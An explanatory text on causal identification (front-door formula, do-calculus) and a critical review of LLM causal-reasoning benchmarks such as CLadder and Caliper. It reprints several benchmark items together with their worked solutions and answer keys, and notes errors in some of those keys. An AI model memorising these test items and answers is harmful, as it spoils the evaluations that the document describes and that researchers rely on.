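Another pre-treatment variable to avoid adjusting for is one that affects the treatment and has no other connection with the outcome. If there is also an unobserved confounder, adjusting for this variable increases the bias in linear models. The adjustment removes variation in treatment that the confounder didn't cause, so the confounder accounts for a larger share of what remains. If the arrow from this variable to the treatment has a strength of 0.8, the bias becomes 2.8 times as large.

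Some variables measured after treatment can be adjusted for without introducing bias. If the drug causes a rash that has nothing to do with heart attacks, adjusting for the rash is harmless. The back-door criterion excludes the rash because the drug causes it, but a later, more general adjustment criterion allows such variables.

### The front-door formula

An effect can sometimes be identified even when no set of observed variables satisfies the back-door criterion. In Pearl's example, smoking (X) leads to tar deposits in the lungs (M), which lead to lung cancer (Y). An unobserved genotype (U) may cause both cancer and a craving for nicotine. The arrows are X → M → Y, U → X and U → Y. The back-door path X ← U → Y is open, and we cannot block it without measuring the genotype.

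We can still find the effect of smoking by working out the effects of its two stages:

1. **Smoking to tar.** The only back-door path from X to M is X ← U → Y ← M. It contains a collider at Y, so it is already blocked. Therefore P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x).
2. **Tar to cancer.** The only back-door path from M to Y is M ← X ← U → Y. Smoking blocks it, so we adjust for smoking: P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) · P(x′). The symbol x′ runs over both smokers and non-smokers, whichever value x we are setting.
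3. **Both together.** In this graph, smoking affects cancer only through tar. The cancer rate under do(x) is therefore the rate at each level of tar, weighted by how common that level would be under do(x).

Combining these steps gives the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) · Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) · P(x′)

For example, suppose half of a population smokes. The numbers below are invented, and the cancer rates are much higher than real ones.

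| | Share with tar | Cancer rate with tar | Cancer rate without tar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 90% | 31% | 21% |
| Non-smokers | 10% | 19% | 9% |

Overall, 30% of smokers get cancer and 10% of non-smokers do, so the naive difference is +20 points. To apply the front-door formula, we first find the effect of tar on cancer. If everyone had tar, the cancer rate would be 0.5 × 31 + 0.5 × 19 = 25%. If no one did, it would be 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × 9 = 15%. If everyone smoked, 90% of people would have tar, and the cancer rate would be 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 15 = 24%. If no one smoked, 10% would have tar, and the rate would be 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 15 = 16%. So the ATE of smoking is +8 points, and the other 12 points of the naive difference come from the genotype.

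Ordinary adjustment for tar would give +12 points, the difference between smokers and non-smokers with the same amount of tar. This removes the effect of smoking and keeps the confounding. The front-door formula also uses a variable that the treatment affects, but in two separate steps. Pearl pointed out that this went against most of the statistical literature, which warned researchers not to adjust for anything the treatment affects.

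The formula depends on strong assumptions. Smoking must affect cancer only through tar, and the genotype must affect tar only through smoking. There must also be some smokers without tar and some non-smokers with it. The first assumption is probably false in reality, since smoke contains other carcinogens.

### The three rules of do-calculus

*Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* notes that the back-door and front-door criteria cover only some of the effects identifiable from a graph.

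For the others, this 2019 paper uses do-calculus, a set of three rules that Pearl introduced in 1995. Each rule lets us rewrite a probability that contains a do-operator if a certain d-separation holds in the graph. If we can use these rules to remove every do-operator from P(y | do(x)), the effect is identified and the final expression is its estimand.

In the rules below, X, Y, Z and W are any sets of variables that don't overlap. The rules use the modern notation from Pearl's *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012).

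**Rule 1, ignoring an observation.**

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

This holds if X and W d-separate Y from Z after we delete all arrows into X. Once someone has set X, we can ignore any observation that carries no further information about Y.

**Rule 2, exchanging an action for an observation.**

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

Setting Z and observing Z give the same distribution for Y if X and W d-separate Y from Z after we delete all arrows into X and all arrows out of Z. Deleting the arrows out of Z leaves only its back-door paths, so the condition is met when X and W block all of those paths.

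**Rule 3, ignoring an action.**

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

This holds if X and W d-separate Y from Z after we delete all arrows into X and into those members of Z that are not upstream of W. We can ignore an action that cannot affect Y. The exception for variables upstream of W is necessary because a consequence of Z is evidence about the causes of Z in undisturbed data, but not once someone has set Z.

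*Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012; first presented in 2006) shows that Rule 1 is redundant. Whenever it applies, we can use Rule 2 to turn the observation into an action and then Rule 3 to delete the action.

The rules justify the third step of the front-door derivation, where we combined the two stages. By the laws of probability,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(y | do(x), m) · P(m | do(x))

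We already know the last factor, but P(y | do(x), m) still contains a do-operator, and no rule removes it directly. Pearl therefore adds a second do-operator. Rule 2 turns the observation of tar into an action, giving P(y | do(x), do(m)), because setting smoking has cut the only back-door path from tar to cancer. Rule 3 then deletes do(x), because smoking can't affect cancer once someone has set the amount of tar. This leaves P(y | do(m)), which we found by adjusting for smoking.

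### An algorithm that always gives an answer

This derivation required a detour, and a longer derivation might require several. If we fail to remove the do-operator, the effect may be unidentified, or we may have missed a step. Tikka and Karvanen (2018) observe in *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect* that the rules do not directly indicate which is the case. In 1995, Pearl did not know whether the rules were sufficient to derive every identified effect.

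Tian and Pearl (2002), in *A General Identification Condition for Causal Effects*, draw a double-headed arrow between two observed variables that share an unobserved cause, and put variables in the same group if a chain of double-headed arrows connects them. The joint distribution then splits into one factor for each group, and we can calculate every factor from observed data. They prove that the effect of X on all the other variables together is identified exactly when no chain of double-headed arrows connects X to any of its children.

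In the smoking graph, the genotype becomes a double-headed arrow between smoking and cancer. Those two variables form one group, and tar forms another by itself. The distribution splits into

P(x, m, y) = [P(x) · P(y | x, m)] · [P(m | x)]

Smoking's only child is tar, which is in the other group, so the effect is identified. To calculate it, we sum the factor for smoking's group over all values of smoking and leave the other factor unchanged. This gives P(m | x) · Σ_x′ P(x′) · P(y | m, x′), and summing over m gives the front-door formula directly. If smoking also had a direct arrow to cancer, it would have a child in its own group, and the effect would not be identified.

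This condition can be stricter than necessary when we only want the effect on one outcome. Huang and Valtorta's algorithm handles the general case. It discards variables that cannot affect the outcome once X is set, and divides the rest into groups. For each group, it tries to extract the required factor from the observed distribution by repeatedly summing out irrelevant variables and dividing what is left into smaller groups. It either returns a formula or reports failure.

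The algorithm is sound, meaning that any formula it returns is correct. It is also complete, meaning that it fails only when the effect is not identified. When it fails, no other derivation can succeed, because two models exist with the same graph and observed probabilities but different effects.

Huang and Valtorta then showed that Rules 2 and 3, together with the ordinary rules of probability, can reproduce every step of the algorithm. Do-calculus is therefore complete too, meaning that some sequence of its rules will remove the do-operators from any identified effect. Shpitser and Pearl proved this independently, and extended it to effects within subgroups in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012), also first presented in 2006. Software such as the package by Tikka and Karvanen now derives the formulas automatically.

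These results assume we know nothing about the equations beyond what the graph implies. With further assumptions, we can identify more effects. For example, if an unobserved variable confounds X and Y, the graph alone does not identify the effect of X on Y. But we can calculate the effect if the equations are linear and a third variable affects Y only through X and is unrelated to the confounder.

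The results also assume that we have the joint distribution of all the observed variables. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, found that do-calculus can fail when we have only separate tables that each cover some of these variables. In their graph, an unobserved variable affects X and Z, X affects W, and Z affects T. The available tables cover X with Z, X with T, and Z with W, and the task is to find the joint distribution of W and T.

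The three tables always determine the answer, but no sequence of rules produces it. In the family of models that Kivva and colleagues use for their proof, we can find the association between W and T by multiplying the associations in two of the tables and dividing by the association between X and Z. If X and Z are independent, this formula gives zero divided by zero, even though the answer is that W and T are independent. A derivation by the rules would have to produce a single formula of sums, products and ratios that works in every case, and they prove that no such formula exists.

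### When nobody knows the true graph

This method starts from a causal graph, and researchers rarely know the true one. Pearl called this the method's basic limitation, and acknowledged that researchers usually cannot use observational data to test the assumptions in the graph. The blood pressure table is an extreme case, since its data can't rule out any of the six graphs.

The strongest assumptions in a causal graph are the arrows left out. An arrow from A to B allows a direct effect of any size, including a negligible one, whereas leaving the arrow out assumes there is no direct effect. A cautious analyst can therefore add arrows wherever there is doubt, but adding an arrow can never make an unidentified effect identified, and it often makes an identified effect unidentified. In the original blood pressure graph, allowing for one unobserved common cause of drug use and heart attacks is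 enough to make the effect unidentified.

If the graph is right, the drug lowers the heart attack rate by 2.0 points. Anyone who disputes this number has to dispute a particular arrow or the absence of one, which is more useful than a general complaint that correlation isn't causation. Researchers can also repeat the calculation with other plausible graphs, or ask how strong an unobserved confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Still, no algorithm will settle a disagreement between experts about the graph, and careful calculation won't correct a claim based on the wrong graph.

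A test question doesn't have this problem, because whoever writes it can stipulate the graph. The correct answer then follows from the graph and the numbers, whether or not any real drug behaves that way. The question must specify the whole graph, including whether there may be unobserved common causes. The blood pressure table alone doesn't determine whether the effect is −2.0 or +1.2, but the table and the arrows together do, and an evaluator can switch the answer from one to the other by reversing a single arrow.

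## Test questions generated from a causal graph

Testing a model with reversed arrows requires many questions whose correct answers follow from a stated graph. *CLadder* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a program to generate such questions. Its name refers to the ladder of causation, Pearl's term for the three levels of question. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 380 citations of *CLadder* and more than 20 other evaluations that used its data.

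### From a graph to a question

An item is one test question together with its graph, data and correct answer. CLadder's program starts with the graph and writes the English last. *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?* (Shrestha, Malberg and Groh, 2025) reprints the example item below with its solution.

1. **Choose a graph.** CLadder's graphs have three or four variables, each with two possible values, and follow common patterns such as confounding, mediation and colliders. In this one, a CEO's decision to fire an employee affects a manager and a director, and each of them affects whether the employee is fired.
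2. **Choose a query.** Here it is the ATE of the manager signing a termination letter on the employee being fired.
3. **Derive the estimand.** The only back-door path is manager ← CEO → director → employee. Adjusting for the CEO's decision blocks it, so the adjustment formula applies and the item needs no data on the director.
4. **Supply the probabilities.** The program draws numbers for the whole model, then works out the ones that the estimand needs. The CEO decides to fire the employee in 26% of cases. In those cases, the employee is fired 81% of the time if the manager signs and 43% if not. In the other cases, the figures are 98% and 63%.
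5. **Attach a story.** Templates turn the arrows, the probabilities and the query into English sentences.
6. **Compute the answer.** The ATE is 0.26 × (81 − 43) + 0.74 × (98 − 63), or about +36 points. The question is whether signing will decrease the chance of being fired, so the correct answer is "no".

The program can ask about an increase or a decrease, which helps balance the answers. Among the 8,690 ordinary-story items that Shrestha and colleagues drew on, exactly half have the answer "yes", so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

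CLadder's questions open with an instruction to imagine a self-contained world with no causes or conditions beyond those mentioned. This rules out unobserved common causes. In *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024) considered CLadder perhaps the most advanced causal benchmark then available, but doubted that a model would necessarily follow the instruction.

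The questions cover ten types of query. Some concern association, such as whether an outcome is more common among the treated. Others concern the ATE, the effect on the treated, or the natural direct and indirect effects. The effect on the treated is again hard to place among Pearl's levels. Clarke and colleagues list it under interventions, while *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) lists it under counterfactuals.

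One set of numbers can serve several queries. Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *RE-IMAGINE*, print a CLadder item about a couple and their alarm clock. The husband's setting the alarm affects whether his wife sets it, and both affect whether it rings. She sets it 74% of the time if he doesn't and 24% if he does. The alarm rings 8% of the time if neither sets it, 54% if only she does, 41% if only he does and 86% if both do. The original item asks only about the direct effect, but the same numbers answer two other questions:

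| Does the husband's setting the alarm make it more likely to ring? | Quantity | Effect, in points | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | ATE | +9.8 | Yes |
| Apart from his influence on his wife | Natural direct effect | +32.3 | Yes |
| Through his influence on his wife | Natural indirect effect | −23.0 | No |

Xu and colleagues also translated 8,365 CLadder items into short Python programs and ran them. The results matched CLadder's own values for all but 60 items. This supports CLadder's arithmetic more strongly than its formulas, because the translation relied partly on CLadder's own causal engine.

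### Ordinary, anti-commonsense and invented-word stories

A model might answer a question about smoking from what it has read about smoking, without using the graph or the numbers. CLadder therefore includes altered versions of some of its stories. Shrestha and colleagues made their own versions of these alterations. In their example item, 87% of mothers smoke, and infant mortality is "high" for 54% of infants with non-smoking mothers and 31% of infants with smoking mothers. The question is whether high infant mortality is less likely than low infant mortality overall.

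- The **ordinary** story is about smoking and infant mortality.
- The **anti-commonsense** story replaces the outcome with something unrelated, so that the mother's smoking affects ice cream sales.
- The **invented-word** story replaces both variables with strings of letters, so that "lkjh" affects "cdre".

The calculation is the same each time. The overall probability is 0.13 × 54% + 0.87 × 31% = 34%, so the answer is "yes".

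With the ordinary story, a model can use both the stated information and what it learned about the world in training. The two conflict in the anti-commonsense story, where a model that relies on its training will answer as if smoking had no effect on ice cream sales. With invented words, the model has no relevant facts to draw on. A model that does well only on ordinary stories is probably relying on facts it learned in training. One that does well on the ice cream story but not on words like "cdre" may need familiar words to keep track of the variables, or it may process unfamiliar strings less accurately. Shrestha and colleagues found only small differences among the three kinds of story for most of the larger models they tested.

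"Ordinary" describes an item's variables and arrows, but its numbers can still be strange. In the smoking item, infants of smokers have lower mortality than infants of nonsmokers. In the firing item, the employee is more likely to be fired when the CEO has not decided to fire them. According to Clarke and colleagues, the generator has an "easy" setting that gives the effects in each story a consistent direction and a "hard" setting that reverses them. A model that ignored the numbers and relied on general knowledge could therefore get ordinary items wrong too.

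### The vaccination item

Jin and colleagues introduce CLadder with an item about vaccination against a disease. Being physically vulnerable affects both whether people get vaccinated and whether they die, and vaccination affects whether they die. Half the population is vulnerable. The item gives these death rates:

| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people | 4% | 7% |
| Strong people | 1% | 5.8% |
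| Overall | 5% | 4.5% |

The question is whether getting vaccinated increases the likelihood of death.

To help models with such questions, Jin and colleagues wrote a prompt called CausalCoT, short for "causal chain of thought". It tells the model to work through six steps, which recover from the text much of what the generator put into it:

1. **Extract the causal graph.** Vulnerability → vaccination, vulnerability → death, vaccination → death.
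2. **Identify the type of query.** The question is about the average treatment effect.
3. **Write the query in symbols.** E[Y | do(X=1)] − E[Y | do(X=0)], where X is vaccination and Y is death.
4. **Collect the relevant data.** These are the four subgroup death rates and the 50% share of vulnerable people.
5. **Derive the estimand.** Vulnerability is the only confounder, so we adjust for it.
6. **Calculate.** 0.5 × (4 − 7) + 0.5 × (1 − 5.8) = −3.9 points.

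Vaccination lowers the death rate, so the answer is "no". A model that compared the overall rates instead would find 5% against 4.5% and answer "yes". Jin and colleagues present the item as an example of Simpson's paradox, in which the overall comparison goes in the opposite direction from the comparison within every group.

But no population can have these death rates. The overall death rate among vaccinated people is a weighted average of the rates for vulnerable and strong vaccinated people, so it must be between 1% and 4%, but the item gives 5%. Among unvaccinated people it must be between 5.8% and 7%, but the item gives 4.5%. The ATE can still be computed because the estimand doesn't use the overall rates.

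Correcting the overall rates would remove the paradox. Whichever people get vaccinated, at most 4% of the vaccinated die and at least 5.8% of the unvaccinated do, so the naive difference would always favour vaccination, as the ATE does. A model that confused the naive difference with the ATE would then answer "no" and be marked correct. To keep the paradox, we have to change a subgroup rate. If 2% of strong unvaccinated people died instead of 5.8%, the four rates would match those in the blood pressure table, where the naive difference and the ATE have opposite signs.

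A program that derives all its figures from one model can't produce such a contradiction, so someone probably wrote the overall rates by hand for the illustration. The contradiction is therefore not evidence that the generated items are inconsistent. But a language model that pointed it out would be right, and its response would be scored as wrong under the answer key.

### Results in 2023 and the CausalCoT prompt

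In 2023, Jin and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 62.03% of CLadder's items correctly, and 70.40% with CausalCoT, where guessing would give 50%. Without CausalCoT, it scored 62.27% on ordinary stories alone, so familiar subject matter hardly helped. Jin and colleagues concluded that language models might still be far from reasoning reliably about causality. Models now score about 94%, although Clarke and colleagues attribute this mostly to superficial patterns in the generator's output.

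CausalCoT did not help GPT-4o, a later and stronger OpenAI model. Shrestha and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 82.0% when asked directly for an answer and 79.6% with CausalCoT. Its score rose to 90.8% when they had it write a program for each item using DoWhy, a Python library for causal inference, and answer after seeing the output. The largest gain was on counterfactual items, which suggests that much of GPT-4o's difficulty was in choosing and applying formulas.

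The six steps also make it easier to see where a model goes wrong. Shrestha and colleagues examined 50 of GPT-4o's wrong answers with CausalCoT and recorded the step containing the first mistake. The model first went wrong when extracting the graph in 3 cases, identifying the query in 18, writing the query in symbols in 17, and collecting the data in 12. All 50 answers went wrong before the step of deriving the estimand. Jin and colleagues had found that GPT-4 struggled with deriving the estimand and with the two steps concerning the query.

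### What each answer format can reveal

A yes-or-no answer about an effect depends only on its sign, and several faulty methods can produce the right sign. Here is what a model could do with the vaccination item:

| Method | Result, in points | Does vaccination increase deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust for vulnerability correctly | −3.9 | No |
| Look only at vulnerable people | −3.0 | No |
| Look only at strong people | −4.8 | No |
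| Average the two groups' differences, ignoring the groups' sizes | −3.9 | No |
| Compare the overall rates | +0.5 | Yes |

Of the four faulty methods, only comparing the overall rates leads to the wrong answer. Asking for the value of the ATE would also expose a model that looked at just one group, but not one that ignored the groups' sizes, because the groups in this example are equally large. If only 20% of people were vulnerable, the ATE would be −4.4 points, and ignoring the sizes would still give −3.9.

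Shrestha and colleagues had to read the models' explanations to find out why answers were wrong. In 100 incorrect answers GPT-4o gave without CausalCoT, the main error was misinterpreting the question in 42, using the wrong formula in 27, relying on intuition instead of calculating in 23 and extracting the wrong data in 8. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, relied on intuition in 40 of its 100 incorrect answers. Yes-or-no answers alone do not show this difference, or how many of the correct answers came from the same mistakes.

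The main drawback of numeric answers is that a model can choose the right formula and then make an arithmetic mistake. Numeric answers also require a more accurate answer key. In the firing item, the wording gives an effect of 36 points, as calculated above. The published solution attaches the 26% to the wrong group, which should give 37 points, and then prints 0.38. The answer to the yes-or-no question is "no" with any of these three figures. If the item had asked for a number, an evaluator using 38 as the key would have marked the correct answer of 36 wrong unless they allowed some tolerance.

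Evaluators can avoid arithmetic by asking which variables to adjust for. In CLadder's simple version, the model judges whether to compare people overall or case by case. Shrestha and colleagues left these items out of their sample because the items don't need formal calculation, and Clarke and colleagues could generate only 74 different ones. *CausalDS* (2026) has more open-ended tasks, in which a model reads a story and has to name one valid adjustment set, list all the minimal ones, or judge whether the ATE is identifiable. A minimal set stops being valid if we remove any variable.

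Such answers show whether a model can read a graph, but small graphs make guessing easy. The firing item has four possible adjustment sets: neither the CEO nor the director, either one alone, or both. Three are valid, since adjusting for either person blocks the back-door path, so a model that picks a set at random will be right 75% of the time. Asking for all the minimal sets is harder, because the model has to name exactly two sets, the CEO alone and the director alone. The M-shaped graph from the previous section is also useful, because a model that adjusts for everything measured before treatment will get it wrong.

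Chen and colleagues made separate tasks of calculating the ATE, choosing back-door and front-door adjustment sets, and deciding whether an effect is identified. They did this because a model may name the right adjustment set but be unable to calculate the effect, or may report the right effect after guessing the set.

Fixed options also limit a model's answers. Yang and colleagues complain that models forced to choose among a few options tend to answer as if a causal relationship exists, whether or not it does. CLadder offers only two options, so a model can't abstain, which would be the right response if the graph didn't identify the effect. It also can't point out that the overall rates in the vaccination item are impossible.

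### What counts as reasoning about an intervention

A score on separate items, whatever their format, can't tell us whether a model used the graph. For that, we need to change an item and see what happens to the answer. Xu and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should perform equally well when someone renames the variables or adds irrelevant information. They also change the assumptions of an item and recompute the correct answer by running its program. These two kinds of change suggest a working definition. A model reasons about interventions to the extent that:

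- its answer **stays the same** when only the wording changes; and
- its answer **changes to the new correct one** when a change to the graph or the query changes the correct answer.

Both parts are necessary, because a model that answers "no" to everything perfectly meets the requirement to stay the same. So does a model that always compares the overall rates, however the question is worded. Both models fail if we ask whether the drug in the blood pressure example increases heart attacks, before and after reversing the arrow. The correct answer changes from "no" to "yes", so the first model is wrong after the reversal and the second is wrong before it. We can also keep the original graph and ask whether heart attacks are more common among people who take the drug, which again changes the correct answer to "yes".

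The change has to alter the correct answer, and not every change does. In the alarm item, Xu and colleagues raise from 8% to 25% the probability that the alarm rings when neither person sets it. The natural direct effect falls from 32 to 28 percentage points, but the correct answer is "yes" both times, so a model that ignored the change would still be marked correct. The evaluator could ask for the value of the effect or choose a change that reverses its sign.

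Invented words are helpful when reversing arrows, because few real stories make equal sense in both directions. A drug can affect blood pressure, and blood pressure can affect who takes the drug, but tar deposits don't plausibly make people smoke. If a model fails to adjust its answer when the arrow from smoking to tar deposits is reversed, it may be relying on prior knowledge about smoking instead of the graph. That explanation is much less likely when the variables are called "lkjh" and "cdre".

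The definition concerns only a model's answers, not how it arrives at them. A program that ran the identification algorithm from the previous section would satisfy the definition if given the right graph and query, and some people would hesitate to call that reasoning. The definition is still useful to someone who wants to act on the answers, because it describes when they are reliable. An evaluator needs many pairs of items to apply it, because a model that guesses will get both answers in a pair right a quarter of the time if the correct ones are "yes" and "no".

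## Whether answers survive a change of wording

A model that reasons about interventions should give the same answer when only the wording changes. A framing is any feature of a prompt that can change while the graph, the data and the correct answer stay the same. Researchers have varied four kinds of framing: the names of the variables, the form of the question, the instructions on how to reason, and pressure from the user.

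### Keeping the comparison fair

The table applies each kind of change to the blood pressure example, where the ATE is −2.0 percentage points.

| What changes | Example | What must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Variable names | "The drug" and "heart attacks" become X1 and X2 | Each variable keeps one label throughout, and the item states the arrows |
| Form of the question | "Does the drug increase heart attacks?" becomes "Does the drug decrease heart attacks?" | The effect in question, with the answer key reversed |
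| Instructions | "Answer yes or no" becomes "List the arrows, then calculate" | The item, and enough room to finish the answer |
| Pressure from the user | The user adds "I think you're wrong" | The evidence |

Variable names are hard to change fairly because readers can infer things from them that the item never states. For example, readers know that patients are "assigned" a drug before "taking" it. If the item doesn't spell out the arrows in its causal graph, readers must infer some of them from the names, so replacing the names makes the question harder even for someone who reasons perfectly.

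Swapping "increase" for "decrease" in the question changes the correct answer from "no" to "yes", even though the effect is still −2.0 points. The answer changes only when the effect isn't zero. A drug with no effect neither increases nor decreases heart attacks, so the answer to both questions is "no".

When a test pressures a model to change its answer, the objections must not add new evidence. If a user objects that some unmeasured factor affects both drug use and heart attacks, the graph has changed, and the model should withdraw its answer. By contrast, "I think you're wrong" gives no information about the drug. Disagreement between people can be a good reason to reconsider, since the other person may know something, but a self-contained item already includes everything needed to answer it.

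### Accuracy gap and flip rate

The accuracy gap is the share of items a model gets right in the original wording minus the share it gets right in the new wording. The flip rate is the share of items on which the model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If a is the share that goes from right to wrong, and b is the share that goes from wrong to right, then

accuracy gap = a − b

flip rate = a + b

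If rewording the questions changes 20% of answers from right to wrong and another 20% from wrong to right, the accuracy gap is zero even though 40% of the answers flipped. The gap is therefore only a minimum for the flip rate. If a model's accuracy falls from 72% to 61%, the flip rate could be anywhere from 11% to 67%.

Some models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt may produce different answers. For those models, an evaluator also needs the flip rate between two runs of the same prompt.

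### Replacing names with placeholders

Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, replaced the variable names in CLadder's ordinary stories with placeholders, so that "smoking" became X1 and "cancer" became X2. They left the numbers, the query and the answer key alone. They used 1,500 items, 500 from each of Pearl's three levels, and asked for a one-word answer. Five small models, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had these average scores:

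| Items | Original names | Placeholders | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 50.8% | 51.2% | −0.4 |
| Intervention | 61.8% | 54.2% | 7.6 |
| – ATE | 72.0% | 61.3% | 10.7 |
| – Collider bias | 58.5% | 50.8% | 7.7 |
| – Back-door adjustment | 53.1% | 48.3% | 4.8 |
| Counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% | 2.7 |

All five models did worse on interventional items with placeholders. So did eight of nine larger models, which have at least 70 billion parameters. The average for all nine fell 6.7 points, from 64.2% to 57.5%. Models from 2025 and 2026 were no more stable, losing between 5.0 and 9.8 points.

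Yu and Zhou conclude that the models' scores on such items reflect memorised associations between familiar words more than causal inference. The ATE items, which lost the most, are also the ones that most resemble claims a model will have read many times, such as that smoking causes cancer. The change in score also depended on the story. Vaccine items lost 21.3 points, obesity items 16.7 and smoking items 12.1, while items about water gained 8.8. But penguin items lost 18.5 points on average, and it isn't obvious what a model would have memorised about penguins.

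Yu and Zhou also argue that if placeholders simply made every question harder, accuracy on association items would have fallen too. This argument is weak, because the models scored 50.8% on association items with the original names. They were already guessing, so harder questions would not have lowered their accuracy. Accuracy may have fallen most on ATE items partly because those were the ones the models could answer with the original names. But that can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on one type of counterfactual item started at 60.6% and fell only 2.8 points.

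### Did the renaming break some questions?

Yu and Zhou print three items that one model, Qwen2.5-14B, answered correctly with the original names and incorrectly with placeholders. In one, the question is whether taking all assigned drugs increases the chance of freckles. Freckles occur in 30% of patients not assigned the treatment and 29% of those assigned it. Assignment raises the share of patients who take all their drugs from 18% to 59%. If assignment is random and affects freckles only through the drugs, we can divide the difference in freckles (−1 point) by the difference in the share taking all their drugs (0.41), as we did for the effect on compliers. The result is about −2.4 points, so the correct answer is "no".

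In the renamed version, freckles are X3 in the data, but the question asks about X2, which stands for the word "treatment" in the data. A model that takes the labels literally will therefore look for a link between taking the drugs and being assigned the treatment. It will find a strong positive one, since assigned patients are much more likely to take their drugs. Qwen2.5-14B answered "yes".

The second item asks whether drinking coffee makes an alarm more likely to ring. The program replaced "drinking" but not "drink", so the question is about "X2 coffee" while the data still refer to people who "drink coffee". In the third item, "having a sister" becomes "X3 a sister", which is ungrammatical but consistent.

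None of the three items, as printed, lists the arrows of its graph. Yu and Zhou write that the graph is still present after renaming. But if the models saw only the printed text, they had to infer the graph from the story, and the placeholders removed the clues they needed to do so.

Yu and Zhou acknowledge that some renamed items are ungrammatical, but they don't mention the change of label in the freckles item. They chose these three examples because the model's confidence fell the most on them, and broken questions are probably more common among such cases than in the full set, so the examples don't show how common the fault is overall.

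If models guess on broken ATE items, scoring 50% instead of 72%, about half of the ATE items (10.7 / 22) would have to be broken to explain the whole 10.7-point gap. A smaller share would be enough if broken items tend to push models towards the wrong answer, as the freckles item may have done. Broken items probably explain some of the gap, but someone would have to check them to find out how much.

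Yu and Zhou check their interpretation mainly with the invented-word stories. When they replaced the invented words with placeholders, the average gap on interventional items disappeared (−0.04 points). They take this as evidence that losing familiar words, rather than bad grammar, caused most of the drop in the ordinary stories.

But this check doesn't rule out broken questions. The models already scored near 50% on the invented-word items, so broken questions could hardly have lowered their scores. Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" to every interventional item in this group, and Mistral-7B answered "yes" to 92% of them. Invented words are also easier to replace correctly, because a string like "cdre" has no "-ing" form for a program to miss. The same program could therefore break many ordinary items and leave the invented-word items intact.

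The low scores on invented words are better evidence for Yu and Zhou's conclusion than the missing gap is. CLadder's generator produced those items, so they contain no substitution errors before the renaming. The five small models averaged 61.8% on ordinary interventional items and close to 50% on invented-word ones, which suggests they depend on familiar words. But the two averages come from different items, and the models may just process strange strings badly.

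Stronger models don't show the same dependence. Clarke and colleagues note that invented words made essentially no difference in the original CLadder tests, and GPT-5.5 also scores similarly across story types.

### How much a one-word answer can show

Yu and Zhou scored each CLadder answer by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its first word, so the models couldn't write out the several multiplications and additions needed to adjust for a confounder. A model that would adjust correctly if it could write out the steps might instead rely on information about vaccines from its training when it has to answer immediately.

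The result for DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, supports this explanation. The model lost only 3.2 points on CLadder after the renaming. About 20% of its replies contained no usable answer, but it lost points whether Yu and Zhou counted those replies as wrong or left them out. The study included only one such model, so we can't say whether reasoning at length generally makes answers more stable.

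The gaps were much larger on two older benchmarks in the study. The nine larger models lost 29.6 points on CRASS, a set of multiple-choice questions about what would have happened in altered situations, and 18 points on e-CARE, which tests everyday knowledge of causes and effects. These losses are weaker evidence about causal reasoning than the CLadder result, because the questions don't come with a graph and probabilities, and Yu and Zhou replaced every noun in them. Nobody can say whether an X2 would have broken if an X1 had fallen on it, however well they reason. Consistent with this, e-CARE answers went from right to wrong more often on items with more nouns, 21% of the time with up to two nouns and 37% with eight or more.

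A follow-up, *Vernier* (Yu, 2026), investigated whether a model loses the relevant information when the names disappear, or still has it but fails to use it. Yu trained models on 1,500 CLadder items in both versions, with the correct answers. In several Qwen models and one Llama model, the gap closed because performance on the renamed items improved. Yu also copied the model's internal activity at the moment of answering from one version of an item to the other, which could transfer the answer. Both results suggest that the models still had the information. The method worked less well on Phi and Gemma models.

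As Yu points out, a closed gap doesn't prove that a model understands causes. The training items came from CLadder's generator, so a model could have learned a superficial pattern that works whatever the variables are called.

### Reversing the question

Clarke and colleagues found that a model can answer many of CLadder's ATE items by checking whether the item contains "increase" or "decrease" and comparing two of the stated probabilities, so the choice of word can matter more than the graph.

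Asking every question both ways would expose models that favour one answer. In Yu and Zhou's ordinary interventional items, Mistral-7B answered "yes" 81% of the time with the original names and 92% with placeholders. A shift like this could account for part of a gap in accuracy.

The best recent data on polarity come from outside causal inference. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions about law, medicine and finance. For example, a model read someone's account of a dispute and had to say whether it raised a question about courts. Some versions of the question were plain ("Is this a courts question?") and others were negated ("This is not a courts question, correct?"). The models answered between 52% and 61% of the individual yes-or-no questions correctly, and no model answered every version correctly for even one account.

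That last result is less damning than it sounds, because each account came with more than 50 versions and a single mistake was enough to fail. Some versions also included a misleading premise, so polarity was not the only thing that changed. "Yes" is also an ambiguous reply to "This is not a courts question, correct?", since it can mean either that the statement is correct or that it is a courts question. The models had room for only a few words, and none of the questions was about the effect of a treatment. The study gives evaluators a reason to test polarity in causal items, but it does not estimate how much polarity matters there.

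### Instructions and worked examples

If one-word answers are part of the problem, a prompt that asks for reasoning might help. Yu and Zhou tried two such prompts on the five small models, using interventional items:

| Prompt | Original names | Placeholders | Gap, in points | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-word answer | 62.6% | 55.6% | 7.0 | 0.0% |
| Structured form | 57.2% | 53.4% | 3.8 | 3.4% |
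| CausalCoT, shortened to four steps | 30.9% | 25.8% | 5.1 | 48.1% |

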